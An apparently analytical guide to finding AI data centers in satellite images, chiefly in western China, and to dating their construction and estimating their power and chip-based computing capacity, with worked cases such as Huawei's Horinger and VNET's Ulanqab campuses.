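Chinese substations are harder to recognize than American ones because so many are indoors. The Federation gives several reasons for enclosing a substation, including noise, heat and the use of gas-insulated switchgear, which packs high-voltage equipment into sealed metal tubes and needs much less room. From above, an enclosed substation looks like a plain rectangular building, which an analyst trained on American sites could mistake for an office or a pump house. At Khazna's Ajman site, the neighboring power station is also inside a white-roofed building.

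A small windowless building where a line of pylons ends is probably a substation. If the cables run underground, there are no pylons to follow, and the substation's environmental review may be the only way to find it. Generators can also be hidden. Epoch AI refers to a "backup generator enclosure" in front of the halls at Horinger, so an analyst shouldn't expect to see the open rows of generators common in the United States.

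Cooling equipment is therefore the most dependable of the three features in western China. An analyst can practice on Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer*, which outlines the buildings, substations, backup power and cooling at Horinger in different colors. If cooling equipment is clearly visible but the other two features are missing, it's more reasonable to call the site a probable data center than to reject it.

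Some data centers lack the obvious outdoor cooling equipment that would identify them. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips get denser. Analysts could miss an older Chinese data center with indoor cooling for the same reason.

### Reading a whole park

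Stokols's maps of several inland clusters help identify individual buildings. For Hohhot and Zhangjiakou, he used Open Infrastructure Map, a public map based on volunteers' data, to add power plants and electrical infrastructure to his list of data centers.

At Horinger, just south of Hohhot, the list of operators is the most useful evidence. Sinocities lists China Telecom and China Mobile, which already have data centers there, and UCloud, Huawei and three large state banks, which plan to build them. A bank's data center also needs cooling, generators and a substation, so it would pass the three-feature test even if it had no AI chips. The analyst should identify each plot's operator before counting any AI capacity. Where the operator is unknown, the amount of cooling can help the analyst decide what to count, as it did when Epoch AI excluded Huawei's north zone from its estimate.

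Analysts need to be careful when using substations to identify data centers. In Zhangbei County, Zhangjiakou, for example, Alibaba and the operator GDS have data centers near large wind and solar farms, which have their own substations. Those substations send power to the grid, while a data center's substation draws power from it, but the two can look identical from above. The analyst has to follow the power lines to see what each substation connects to, and even then can't assign a shared substation to one customer.

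Gui'an has the same problem on a larger scale. Data centers used 60 percent of the area's electricity in 2023, according to Stokols, so a new substation there may well be for data centers, but it could also be for a factory or a housing district. Its capacity helps estimate a site's power only after the analyst has established what the substation serves.

Volunteers' maps of China are also likely to have gaps, because Chinese law forbids private surveying without permission. A power line missing from Open Infrastructure Map may still exist on the ground. Satellite images are more reliable for confirming what exists, and the map is mainly useful for deciding where to look.

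### Sites that the search misses

A search that starts with text finds projects that somebody has written about, so it tends to miss small data centers, old buildings filled with new servers, and sites whose owners avoid publicity. Epoch AI warns that many data centers below 100 MW could together hold significant computing capacity. Reused buildings are especially hard to spot because no land is cleared, and new cooling units may be the only visible change.

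Epoch AI estimates that its database, the largest open one, covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. To make the estimate, it compared the computing capacity in the database with the total implied by chip sales.

Some of the gap comes from Epoch AI's selection criteria. It prioritizes large sites and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, although it accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States. The 46 percent is a global figure for a database that is still mostly American. Coverage of China could easily be lower, given the blocked websites and less complete permit records.

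The gap matters most for a secret project. Companies usually advertise a new campus to attract customers, and local mayors attend the groundbreaking to get credit for it. A government trying to concentrate chips quietly could avoid this publicity and use existing buildings. The Federation regards automated searches of satellite images as mostly conceptual for now, because they would need a large set of training images and a reliable way to tell data centers from other industry. Until then, an analyst can partly make up for the bias by checking every known industrial park for newly cleared land a few times a year, including parks that nobody has mentioned.

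## Dating construction and telling when a building starts to run

Satellite images can date the construction of a data center to within days or weeks. They are much less precise about when it starts to run, because workers install the servers under a finished roof. At Huawei's Horinger campus, one building looked almost complete from above nearly 15 months before there was good evidence that it was operating.

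### The stages seen from above

The Federation of American Scientists lists eight stages an analyst can track: clearing, planning of the data hall, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, mechanical equipment, and commissioning (testing before use). Paving and fit-out are worth tracking separately, because a site can look tidy while its halls are still empty.

| Stage | What an image shows | Pixel size needed |
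|---|---|---|
| Clearing | Bare soil, new tracks, demolished houses | 10 m |
| Foundations | Dark or pale slabs in the outline of a hall | 1–4 m |
| Frame | A grid of beams, lengthening shadows | 50 cm |
| Roof | One unbroken pale surface | 10 m |
| Cladding | Closed walls, in a slanted view only | 50 cm |
| Cooling and generators | Rows of units on the roof or beside the walls | 50 cm, or 30 cm for chillers |
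| Paving | Roads, car parks, planted strips | 3–4 m |
| Fit-out | Almost nothing, perhaps delivery trucks | No resolution is enough |
| Operation | Turning fans, water vapor | 30 cm |

Builders don't always follow this order. VNET's campus in Ulanqab got chillers before roofs. At Horinger, crews had mostly finished the paving and landscaping around Building 4 by June 2025, apparently before the last of its cooling towers arrived. It's safer to list what a building still lacks than to assume that every stage before the latest visible one is complete.

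### Getting a date from two images

An image shows the state of a site on one day. If a roof is missing in one image and present in the next, it went on somewhere in between. With *t*₁ as the date of the last image without the roof and *t*₂ as the date of the first image with it, the best simple estimate is the midpoint:

date ≈ (*t*₁ + *t*₂) ÷ 2, give or take (*t*₂ − *t*₁) ÷ 2

In clear weather, analysts can date a roof to within two or three days from Sentinel-2 images taken five days apart. The start of operation is harder to date because it requires sharper images, which analysts buy only a few times a year. Horinger's Building 5 was still unfinished on May 12, 2026, and was running on August 18. It therefore started running sometime in those 98 days, which can be written as June 30, plus or minus 49 days.

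Epoch AI counts Building 5 as operational from August 18, the date of the image that showed it running. The building may have started earlier, so August 18 is the latest possible start date.

The errors in two dates add up when an analyst subtracts one from the other. If the clearing date is accurate to within 5 days and the start date to within 49, the construction time could be off by as much as 54 days. Anyone who treats build speed as evidence of state mobilization needs to allow for this error.

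### Signs that a building is running

Turning fans are the best sign of operation in ordinary satellite images. The camera records each color with a separate row of detectors, and the rows pass over the same spot moments apart. The colors of a still object, such as a roof edge, line up, but a fan blade moves between one color and the next, so it appears in several places, each with a different tint. If the camera records two colors a tenth of a second apart and the fan turns twice a second, the blades move 72 degrees between them. Cottier and Bye found these colored "ghosts" on several cooling tower fans at Horinger.

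Colored fringes from spinning fans are easier to detect on cooling towers than on chillers. At WorldView-3's color resolution, a large tower fan is four or five pixels across, while a chiller fan is less than one. Tall objects can also have thin colored edges because the detector rows image them from slightly different angles, so a motionless fan on the same roof is a useful comparison. Even a spinning fan doesn't prove that the servers are busy, since engineers run fans during testing. Fringes on many fans, in two images taken a month or more apart, would be much stronger evidence than one blurred fan.

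Visible water vapor over a cooling tower is also good evidence that a building is running. The vapor becomes visible when warm, damp air from the tower mixes with air too cold to hold all the moisture. Its absence proves little, because a tower at full load may show no plume on a dry summer day in Inner Mongolia, when the surrounding air can absorb the moisture. A site that uses only air-cooled chillers will have no plume in any season.

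A lack of vapor is more informative when a neighboring building has vapor on the same day. In March 2026, Epoch AI saw what looked like vapor above some of the towers on Horinger's Building 1 and none above Building 4, though the weather was presumably the same for both. A crane also still stood over Building 4, and Epoch AI concluded that the building wasn't yet running at full capacity.

Snow can help show which chillers are running. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) describes a December 2025 image in which some chillers on two buildings seemed to have snow in their fan openings. Warm air from a running chiller would have melted the snow, so those units were probably idle and the others running. But data centers need less cooling in freezing weather, so the idle chillers may have been spare capacity.

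Epoch AI had less evidence for three other buildings at Zhangbei. It counted them as operational from September 2025 because their new chillers looked fully installed and the substation was connected to transmission lines. That shows the buildings could run, but not that they did.

Cars and cranes are weaker evidence. The Federation says that vehicles show only that staff are probably on site, and those vehicles could belong to construction workers. Once a crane leaves, the heavy lifting is over. But a crane or a yard full of containers doesn't prove that the data center isn't running yet, because construction can continue after the first servers start. The Federation saw this at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, where part of the grounds still seemed to be a construction yard while the data center was operating.

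Thermal images may eventually show more directly when a data center starts to run. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* promises "objective, timestamped proof" that a site has gone from construction to operation, but SatVu is a vendor describing its own product. It also promises monitoring regardless of weather, which is doubtful because clouds block infrared light. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that clouds leave persistent gaps in monitoring by conventional thermal satellites.

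### The three-month allowance

When analysts have no sign that a building is operating, they estimate how long fit-out takes. Epoch AI allows three months after structural completion, and its operating dates for VNET's Ulanqab campus depend on that estimate.

Building 1 at the site was structurally complete in April 2025, so Epoch AI counts it as running from July 1, with 38 MW of IT power. Buildings 2 and 5 were complete in August, bringing the total to 171 MW on November 1, and Building 4 was complete in September, bringing it to 221 MW on December 1. Satellite images show when each building was finished, but Epoch AI infers the operating dates.

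A longer fit-out allowance would lower the capacity estimate for a few months. If fit-out took six months, only Building 1 would have been running on December 1, 2025, and the campus would have had 38 MW instead of 221 MW. By early March 2026, the two assumptions give the same total. An error in the allowance therefore matters most when estimating the current capacity of a fast-growing campus.

Start dates also affect estimates of computing capacity. Cottier and Bye inferred the type of chip in each building at Horinger from what Huawei was selling about four months before the building opened, so an earlier start date could mean older, slower chips.

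### Huawei's Horinger campus, from clearing to 170 MW

Horinger is a better test than Ulanqab because satellite images show when the large fans on its cooling towers are turning. In the table, "observed" means an image shows the event directly, and "inferred" means Epoch AI deduced it from visible signs. All megawatt figures are estimates, based mainly on a model of the cooling equipment and adjusted for empty racks.

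| Date | Event | IT power | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 8, 2023 | Ceremony, then clearing in all three zones | 0 | Ceremony reported |
| Feb 24, 2025 | Building 1 complete, Building 4 short of several cooling towers, shells of 2 and 5 going up | 0 | Observed |
| Jun 11, 2025 | Building 1 running | 42 MW | Inferred from fans |
| Mar 5, 2026 | Apparent vapor at Building 1, crane over Building 4 | 42 MW | Observed |
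| May 12, 2026 | Building 4 running | 87 MW | Inferred from fans and parked cars |
| Jun 7, 2026 | Building 2 complete, with construction equipment around it | 87 MW | Observed |
| Aug 18, 2026 | Building 5 running | 170 MW | Inferred from fans |
| About Sep 23, 2026 | Acceptance filing for Building 2 | 170 MW | Government announcement |
| Dec 22, 2026 | Building 2 running | 216 MW | Projected |
| Feb 17, 2028 | Building 6 running | 351 MW | Projected |

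Cottier and Bye report that the clearing was easy to see because it involved demolishing villages. The exact day is presumably the day of the ceremony, since even frequent satellite images rarely date clearing to a single day.

About 20 months passed between the ceremony and the first image of Building 1 running. The building may have started running earlier, because it was already complete in February 2025 and Epoch AI's next dated evidence is from June.

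Cooling equipment needs to be complete before the three-month fit-out allowance begins. In February 2025, Building 4 was structurally complete except for several cooling towers. Adding three months to that date would have put the start of operation in May 2025, a year before the evidence supported it, and the campus estimate for June 2025 would have been 87 MW instead of 42 MW.

The allowance worked better for Building 5, which was almost structurally complete on May 12, 2026, and had turning fans by August 18. That leaves at most about three months for the last outside work and the fit-out, though turning fans don't show that every rack was in use. Epoch AI adds a building's whole estimated load on a single date, but operators usually bring servers into use in stages, so the actual load probably rose gradually from 87 to 170 MW.

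The estimate of when Building 2 starts running depends on where the three-month count begins. Counting from the June image gives early September 2026. Epoch AI counted from the acceptance filing in September, which gives late December. Under Chinese construction rules, an owner makes this filing within 15 days after a building passes its final inspection. The filing is good evidence that the building is finished, but it doesn't cover the servers. Even the local government, in its announcement, called it only "a critical step toward the project's entry into operation".

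Epoch AI treated the filing as the point of structural completion because little construction was visible by August 18. The three months could equally be counted from that August image, which would end them in mid-November. As of early December 2026, Building 2's start-up is still a projection. The best way to confirm it would be a sharp image showing the fans turning, preferably taken on a cold day, when any vapor would be easier to see.

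The 2028 date for Building 6 is much less certain. Epoch AI averaged two construction times: about two years from the start of the shell at earlier Horinger buildings, and 550 days at a similar building on Huawei's Wuhu campus. A February 2028 opening implies that the shell started around May 2026. From that start, the Wuhu time alone would put the opening in November 2027, and the Horinger time would put it in May 2028.

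Build times at VNET's Ulanqab campus suggest that the true range is wider. The eastern buildings each took roughly a year from clearing to operation, while the western ones are on course to take about two.

The power estimates also change. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that the estimate for Horinger fell from 184 to 170 MW on November 6, 2026. An analyst who cites one of these estimates should therefore note the dates of both the database entry and the image.

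### Ajman: an announcement compared with images

The Federation of American Scientists has published the most detailed comparison of a builder's announcements with dated images. It covers Khazna's site at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, where the company planned 20 data halls of 5 MW each. The groundbreaking claim of October 2024 matched the images, but the claim of April 21, 2025, that the steel structures were complete did not, at least in the usual sense of the words.

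The Federation relied mainly on the April 3 image of unfinished foundations. An image taken before an announcement can't strictly disprove it, although eighteen days would be a remarkably short time to finish the foundations and put up the steel for a 100,000-square-meter site. The later images are more convincing. In May and June, workers were still laying paler material, probably concrete slabs, over a dark base layer. On August 22, thin metal parts, probably the steel structures, were only nearing completion, and the eastern end of the building was still exposed. By November 13, work on the roof had progressed significantly.

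The announcement was therefore probably at least four months early. The Federation suggests it was either optimistic or timed to make the project seem further along.

The original schedule was also doubtful from the start. Khazna promised to complete the site within 15 months, but data centers usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation. The later date for the first phase, December 2026, is 26 months after the first announcement, which is within that range.

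### Reading Chinese construction news

Ajman shows why an analyst should check each milestone separately, but a single site in another country can't show how often Chinese announcements are early. Reports that work has started have been fairly accurate, with clearing following soon after the ceremonies at both Horinger and Ulanqab. But both campuses were built, so an analyst can infer little from them about projects that stalled after a ceremony.

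English headlines are particularly easy to misread. China Daily's *Huawei cloud data center starts up in Hohhot* (2023) is about the Horinger groundbreaking, which took place 20 months before the first building was seen running. China Daily's *Volcano Engine Computing Power Center launches in Hohhot* (2024) describes a project of ByteDance's cloud business as "officially launched" when a planning committee had only recently approved the design of its first phase. The text of each article makes the project's actual stage clear.

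Despite its headline, Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)* (2026) reports that Envision, a Chinese energy company, commissioned only a first phase of 120 MW in August. Epoch AI lists the campus, in Ulanqab, as operational with 118 MW from November 1. The capacities are close, but the dates are almost three months apart. A fit-out allowance is about that long and may explain the difference.

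Chinese-language reports usually name the milestone more precisely, and each term suggests a different check.

| Term | Meaning | What an image should show |
|---|---|---|
| 签约 | Contract signed | Possibly nothing |
| 开工 | Construction started | Cleared ground within weeks |
| 封顶 | Main structure topped out | Frame at full height, top slab or roof in place |
| 竣工 | Construction completed | Finished exterior, with cooling in place |
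| 投产 or 投运 | In production or operation | Turning fans, or vapor in cold weather |

An October 2026 photo report in Inner Mongolia Daily, *算力项目建设加速推进*, says that the software company Dongfang Guoxin has topped out the first building of a data center in Horinger New Area. A sharp satellite image should therefore show the structure at its full height, but missing cooling equipment wouldn't contradict the report. The site will mainly store and back up industrial data, so it may never need the dense cooling of an AI data center.

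The Securities Times headline *全球运营商最大单体智算中心扩容项目在内蒙古竣工* describes the expansion of a telecom operator's AI data center in Inner Mongolia as completed (竣工). At this stage, the cooling equipment should already be in place. An analyst should list the expansion as built unless other evidence shows that the servers are running.

Gao Zhihua (2026) reported in *和林格尔新区四个智算项目集中开工 总投资152亿元* that four AI data center projects had recently started construction in Horinger New Area, on a total of about 706 mu (47 hectares) of land. That area covers roughly 4,700 Sentinel-2 pixels, so free images should be enough to check whether clearing has begun on all four plots. Builders in Inner Mongolia often stop outdoor concrete work in winter, so a lack of foundations in January would mean little. If a plot still has no foundations by early summer, the reported start was probably a ceremony held well before the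 work began.

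## Estimating power and computing capacity from cooling plant and substations

A data center can run only as many servers as its cooling equipment can keep cool, so an analyst who counts that equipment in a satellite image can estimate the data center's power, usually to within a factor of 1.4. Estimating computing capacity from power is harder, because the analyst has to know or guess which chips are inside.

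### From fans to megawatts

The calculation starts with the type of cooling unit, the number of units and the number of fans on each. Epoch AI converts these into a heat capacity with a statistical model, which it fitted to manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products. An air-cooled chiller's capacity rises with its number of fans. For a cooling tower, the diameter of the fans matters too. The rest is arithmetic:

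IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the plant has to remove along with the servers' heat. It lies between 1 and the peak PUE. According to SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2*, cooling typically takes 60 to 80 percent of the electricity that doesn't go to IT equipment, which leaves 20 to 40 percent for electrical losses, lighting and offices. At a peak PUE of 1.4, those smaller items add 8 to 16 percent to the heat from the servers, so the overhead is around 1.1. It's higher where cooling towers serve indoor chillers, because the towers also have to remove heat from the chillers' compressors.

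Where it has no better figure, Epoch AI sets the peak PUE at 1.4 for most operators and at 1.2 for hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon. It bases these values partly on an industry average of 1.44 for data centers of 30 MW or more and Google's 2025 average of 1.09. Air cooling tends to need a higher value than evaporative cooling, so 1.2 would probably be too low for a Chinese campus that relies on chillers, even in a cool climate.

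One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. The model estimates its cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. With an overhead of 1.1, that would support 191 MW of IT power, and with a peak PUE of 1.2 the building would need about 230 MW in all. A fan's airflow is roughly proportional to its area, so an analyst who reads 5.5 meters as 5 meters, an error of one pixel at 50-centimeter resolution, will underestimate the capacity by about 17 percent.

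The formula counts every unit on the roof, including spares and units meant for later tenants. Globaia (2026), which hosts a September copy of Epoch AI's data, includes a building in Melbourne that had 53 chillers in May 2026. Epoch AI judged that these could cool more than the 18,400 Nvidia chips the operator had announced, so it counted only the 41 MW allocated to those chips. In western China, operators often make no such announcement, so an analyst would have to count every chiller on a similar building.

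### How far off the model can be

A permit for the Omaha building gives an independent check. It lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's rule of thumb, every three gallons per minute provide one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 watts of cooling:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

Epoch AI has found the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its model's estimates were less than 1 percent off in both. For other sites it has less direct reference values, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and the model's estimates range from 77 to 118 percent of those values. Further analysis suggests that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the model estimates 200 MW, the true figure is therefore probably between 143 and 280 MW.

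The errors could be larger in western China, because most of the sites in Epoch AI's database are American. The range of 77 to 118 percent also doesn't come from an independent test, because Epoch AI tuned the model on some of the same reference data after initially finding larger errors. Based on manufacturers' specifications, the true capacity could be half or twice the model's figure, depending on the operating conditions the designer chose. The same chiller can usually remove more heat in Ulanqab than in Texas because the air is cooler.

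Mistaking one type of cooling unit for another causes the worst errors. When Epoch AI applied its cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers, which have large fans like those of a cooling tower but don't evaporate water. Air that picks up water vapor can carry away several times as much heat as air that only gets warmer, so a condenser removes much less heat than a cooling tower with the same fans. A plume of vapor on a cold day would suggest a cooling tower. If no plume is visible, an analyst can compare the estimate with the power of similar buildings. An estimate several times higher suggests that the units were misidentified.

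Estimates improve when several kinds of evidence agree. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources, some of them direct reports of power and others based on cooling or chips. These gave between 139 and 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. At xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the cooling calculations gave a range of roughly 200 to 500 MW, while the published capacity was 300 MW. That range includes the published figure but is too wide to help much in deciding whether a builder had exaggerated capacity by half.

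### What a substation adds

A substation allows a separate estimate because its transformers limit how much power the site can take from the grid. Each transformer has a rating in megavolt-amperes (MVA), a little more than the number of megawatts it can deliver. Designers normally provide enough spare capacity for the site to keep running if one transformer fails. A rough formula is therefore

maximum facility power ≈ (number of transformers − 1) × rating × 0.95

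where 0.95 is a typical factor for converting MVA to megawatts. Three 63 MVA transformers could reliably supply about 120 MW. At a peak PUE of 1.4, that is enough for 86 MW of IT power. Some data centers take two separate supplies, each able to carry the whole load, and in that case only half of the transformer capacity counts.

A substation's voltage roughly indicates the rating of its transformers. In China, transformers are commonly rated at 40 to 63 MVA in a 110-kilovolt substation and 120 to 240 MVA in a 220-kilovolt one. Qinghai uses 330 kilovolts where most provinces use 220. Higher-voltage lines have taller pylons and wider gaps between the wires. The substation's name is a better guide to its voltage, since Chinese documents usually include the voltage in the name, as in 220千伏变电站.

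A substation's capacity limits how much grid power a site can draw, but it doesn't show how much the site is drawing, because utilities build substations ahead of demand and other customers may share them. An analyst can therefore use it to reject an estimate that is too high, but not to confirm a lower one. If the cooling plant suggests 300 MW and the transformers can deliver 120 MW, either one of the estimates is wrong or the site has another power supply, like the gas plant at Colossus 2.

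The Federation tried a simple version of this method at the first Colossus site. The local utility had published an annotated image that labeled a planned substation 150 MW. A third substation in a later image was about the same size, so the Federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. In May 2025 the utility announced that it expected a further 150 MW that fall, which supported the inference. But the substation labeled 150 MW was supplying 142 MW, and the Federation concluded that exact estimates might not be possible from images.

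An unfinished substation is more informative, because the chillers may have no running servers to cool until it connects the site to the grid. At a data center near Richmond, Virginia, some chillers were on the first building by February 2025, but the substation was still under construction in November. Epoch AI counted the building's 48 MW only from February 2026, according to data hosted by Globaia. An analyst relying on the chillers alone could have counted it a year too early.

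In China the transformers are often indoors, which hides most of this evidence. The Federation could compare substation sizes in Memphis because both substations were open yards in the same city. A Chinese substation with compact switchgear can deliver the same power from a much smaller plot than an open yard, so its capacity is hard to estimate from its footprint. Archive images taken before the roof was built may show the transformer bays. The substation's environmental review is more useful because it usually lists the number and rating of the main transformers (主变). It may give separate figures for the current phase (本期) and the final one (远期), and only the current phase contributes to the power the site can draw now.

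### From megawatts to chips

To estimate the number of chips, Epoch AI divides IT power by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the equipment around it:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking inside an AI server. IT overhead covers other equipment in the data hall, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.14. For Nvidia chips, it calculates the server overhead from data sheets. For other makes, including Huawei's, it uses a combined factor of 1.74 for both overheads. A final step gives the computing capacity:

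H100e = number of chips × 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ 1.979 quadrillion

Using speeds from chip data sheets can easily double an estimate of computing capacity. Nvidia usually lists speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic, and those figures are twice what applies to most work. Product names can also lead to miscounting, because one GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 chips. According to Epoch AI, industry sources that mention 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 B200s.

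If the number of chips is public, analysts can instead estimate power from computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) uses a company filing that described about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI took this to mean server power and multiplied it by 1.14 to get 239 MW of IT power. Analysts can also check whether a planned site has enough electricity for the chips in its documents, as with the reported Nvidia project in Yiwu, Xinjiang.

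Colossus 2 also provides a recent check on the cooling model. In June 2026, the filing implied about 830 MW of server power, which converts to 946 MW of IT power. The cooling equipment suggested about 850 MW of IT power, which is about 10 percent lower but still well within the model's usual error.

When Epoch AI doesn't know which chip a data center uses, it infers the chip from sales shortly before the building opened, as it did at Horinger. This works best when the owner makes its own chips. Huawei is unlikely to fill its Horinger campus with a competitor's chips, but a landlord such as VNET will house whatever chips its tenant uses.

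### VNET's campus in Ulanqab

The published estimate for VNET's campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, depends heavily on assumptions. Epoch AI estimates the campus's IT power at 221 MW, based on the cooling equipment of four buildings. The total leaves out Building 3, which was getting its final roof in August 2025. If Building 3 is running and is about the average size of the other four, the campus has closer to 276 MW.

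The Epoch AI image viewer for Ulanqab outlines the cooling units, substation and backup power, so readers can make their own count. At Colossus 2, 121 air-cooled chillers could support about 200 MW, or 1.65 MW each. If Ulanqab's chillers were the same size, the estimated 221 MW would take about 134 of them. Since chillers vary in size, a count far from 134 would be a reason to count the fans on each unit, but it wouldn't disprove the estimate.

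VNET isn't a hyperscaler, so the default peak PUE is 1.4 and facility power is about 309 MW. The campus would need seven 63 MVA transformers at 110 kV or three 180 MVA transformers at 220 kV, according to the transformer formula. If the campus's environmental review showed a single 110 kV substation with three transformers and no other supply, the 221 MW estimate would be wrong.

Epoch AI assumes that the chips are Huawei's Ascend 910C. Its data give 161,296 of them, which works out at 1,370 watts per chip with all overheads, or about 790 watts for the chip alone. Each is worth about 0.76 H100e:

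161,296 × 0.76 ≈ 123,000 H100e

Analysts can test this assumption against chip sales. Cottier and Bye cite an estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026. Ulanqab would hold 18 percent of these, and Horinger 11 or 12 percent. Two campuses in one province could hold almost 30 percent of all 910Cs sold, since they are among the largest AI sites in China. But the more large sites analysts assume use the 910C, the less plausible the assumption becomes for all of them.

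The tenant is even less certain than the chip. VNET describes the campus as oriented toward large language models and says it handles requests related to training. Epoch AI's suggestion that the tenant is ByteDance is speculative but reasonable. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's delivered data center capacity and rents nearly all of it. But that makes ByteDance a likely tenant for almost any large rented campus in the country, so its market share is weak evidence that it rents this one. The tenant's identity also matters for estimating computing capacity, because a tenant with a stock of Nvidia chips might have installed those instead of Huawei's.

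Two other figures in the Ulanqab entry are derived from the same power estimate, so neither is separate evidence for it. The capital cost of $8.4 billion is 221 MW multiplied by Epoch AI's standard $38 billion per gigawatt. The projection of 388,000 H100e on 700 MW in late 2027 uses today's computing capacity per megawatt, which amounts to assuming that every future building will also hold 910Cs.

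### Similar power, very different computing capacity

Alibaba's campus at Zhangbei and Huawei's at Horinger have almost the same IT power, but Horinger has about two and a half times as much computing capacity. The difference comes from the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Zhangbei uses Nvidia's H20, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with US export rules for China. One H20 is equivalent to 0.15 H100e, so about 213,000 of them provide 32,000 H100e. The table also includes the Nebraska site in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) for comparison, which uses Google's own chips, called TPUs.

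| Site | Chips | IT power | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 169 MW | 32,000 | 190 |
| Huawei Horinger | Ascend 910C, some 910B | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |
| VNET Ulanqab | Ascend 910C (assumed) | 221 MW | 123,000 | 560 |
| Google Omaha | Several TPU generations | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |

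The range from Zhangbei to Colossus 2 is a factor of six. The cooling model would very rarely be wrong by that much, so the choice of chip usually matters more than anything an analyst can measure on the roof.

These ratios change as operators install new chips. Epoch AI projects that by late 2028, Omaha's power will rise by two thirds and its computing capacity will more than quadruple. At Horinger, the next building is due to hold newer Ascend 950 chips, but Epoch AI's projection implies only about 270 H100e per megawatt there, much less than for the 910C.

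An H100e counts peak 8-bit speed, whether a chip works with integers or floating-point numbers. The 910C gets its 8-bit speed from integer arithmetic, while most leading training runs use 8-bit floating-point numbers, as far as Epoch AI knows. A developer training on the 910C would probably use a 16-bit format at half the speed. The Ascend 950 supports 8-bit floating-point numbers, so it may be better for training than its H100e figure suggests. ChinaTalk cautions against relying on operations per second alone. The H20, for instance, can move data in and out of memory faster than an H100, which helps when a finished model is answering users. The figure of 32,000 H100e therefore probably understates how useful Zhangbei is for serving Alibaba's customers, and the figure of 123,000 H100e probably overstates how useful Ulanqab is for training.

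### A range for Ulanqab

The Ulanqab estimate is more useful with a range, because it is uncertain even if the chips are 910Cs. The power estimate has an 80 percent chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Power per chip is also uncertain. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1,370 watts per 910C in Ulanqab and about 1,570 in the all-910C buildings at Horinger, so a factor of 1.2 seems a fair allowance.

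Occupancy is the hardest to judge. Horinger's estimate subtracts about 24 percent for empty racks, but Epoch AI's description of the Ulanqab estimate mentions no such discount. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* describes reports of overcapacity and of plans to sell surplus computing power. Everlyn and colleagues also find high vacancy, but they find a shortage of capacity suited to AI, so a new campus built for language models could be much fuller than average. A central value of 80 percent with a factor of 1.25 either way covers occupancy from 64 to 100 percent.

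If the three errors are independent, they combine as

combined factor = exp √(ln² 1.4 + ln² 1.2 + ln² 1.25) ≈ 1.56

Accounting for the empty racks lowers the central estimate from 123,000 to 98,000 H100e. Dividing and multiplying 98,000 by 1.56 gives a range of 63,000 to 153,000, and most of the range's width comes from uncertainty in the power estimate. The other rows below repeat these steps for other chips. The H20 estimate uses Zhangbei's computing capacity per megawatt, and the estimate for Nvidia's B300 uses that of a data center in Dalton, Georgia.

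| If the chips are | Central estimate | 80 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 33,000 H100e | 21,000–52,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 98,000 H100e | 63,000–153,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 204,000 H100e | 131,000–317,000 |

The top of the H20 range is below the bottom of the 910C range. Better images could narrow each range but wouldn't show which chip the campus uses. Export controls make B300s unlikely at such a large campus, and the 910C is the most reasonable assumption for one that filled up in late 2025. Reporting the 910C range and stating that assumption is clearer than merging all three rows into a range of 21,000 to 317,000, which would be too wide to compare with anything.

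The range for the 910C is, if anything, too narrow. At the 90 percent level it would run from about 56,000 to 174,000, with the top about three times the bottom. In Cottier and Bye's 90 percent interval for Horinger, the top is almost four times the bottom, even though they have better evidence about the owner and the chips there.

### Heim and Pilz's objection

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing resources behind AI, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their argument, the number of chips, their type and the power they consume are hard to determine from an image.

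They are clearly right about the type of chip, and that makes the number of chips uncertain too. The 221 MW at Ulanqab could power about 280,000 H20s, 161,000 910Cs or 100,000 B300s. The Federation concedes that images can't show the hardware inside a building, but replies that they can still be used to verify construction independently and support broad estimates of capacity.

The objection about power applies more to consumption than to capacity. Heim and Pilz wrote about a year before Epoch AI launched its database, and the cooling model's results since then show that analysts can estimate power capacity reasonably well. Consumption is harder to estimate because, as the Federation points out, an analyst can count cooling towers but can't determine how fast their fans are running. The estimates therefore describe what a site could use. At the usual 60 to 80 percent of capacity, Ulanqab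 would draw about 185 to 250 MW of facility power, though a half-empty site would use less.

Thermal images can't yet measure power consumption. Operators often spread the load across many chillers, so 100 warm units could each be running at a third of capacity.

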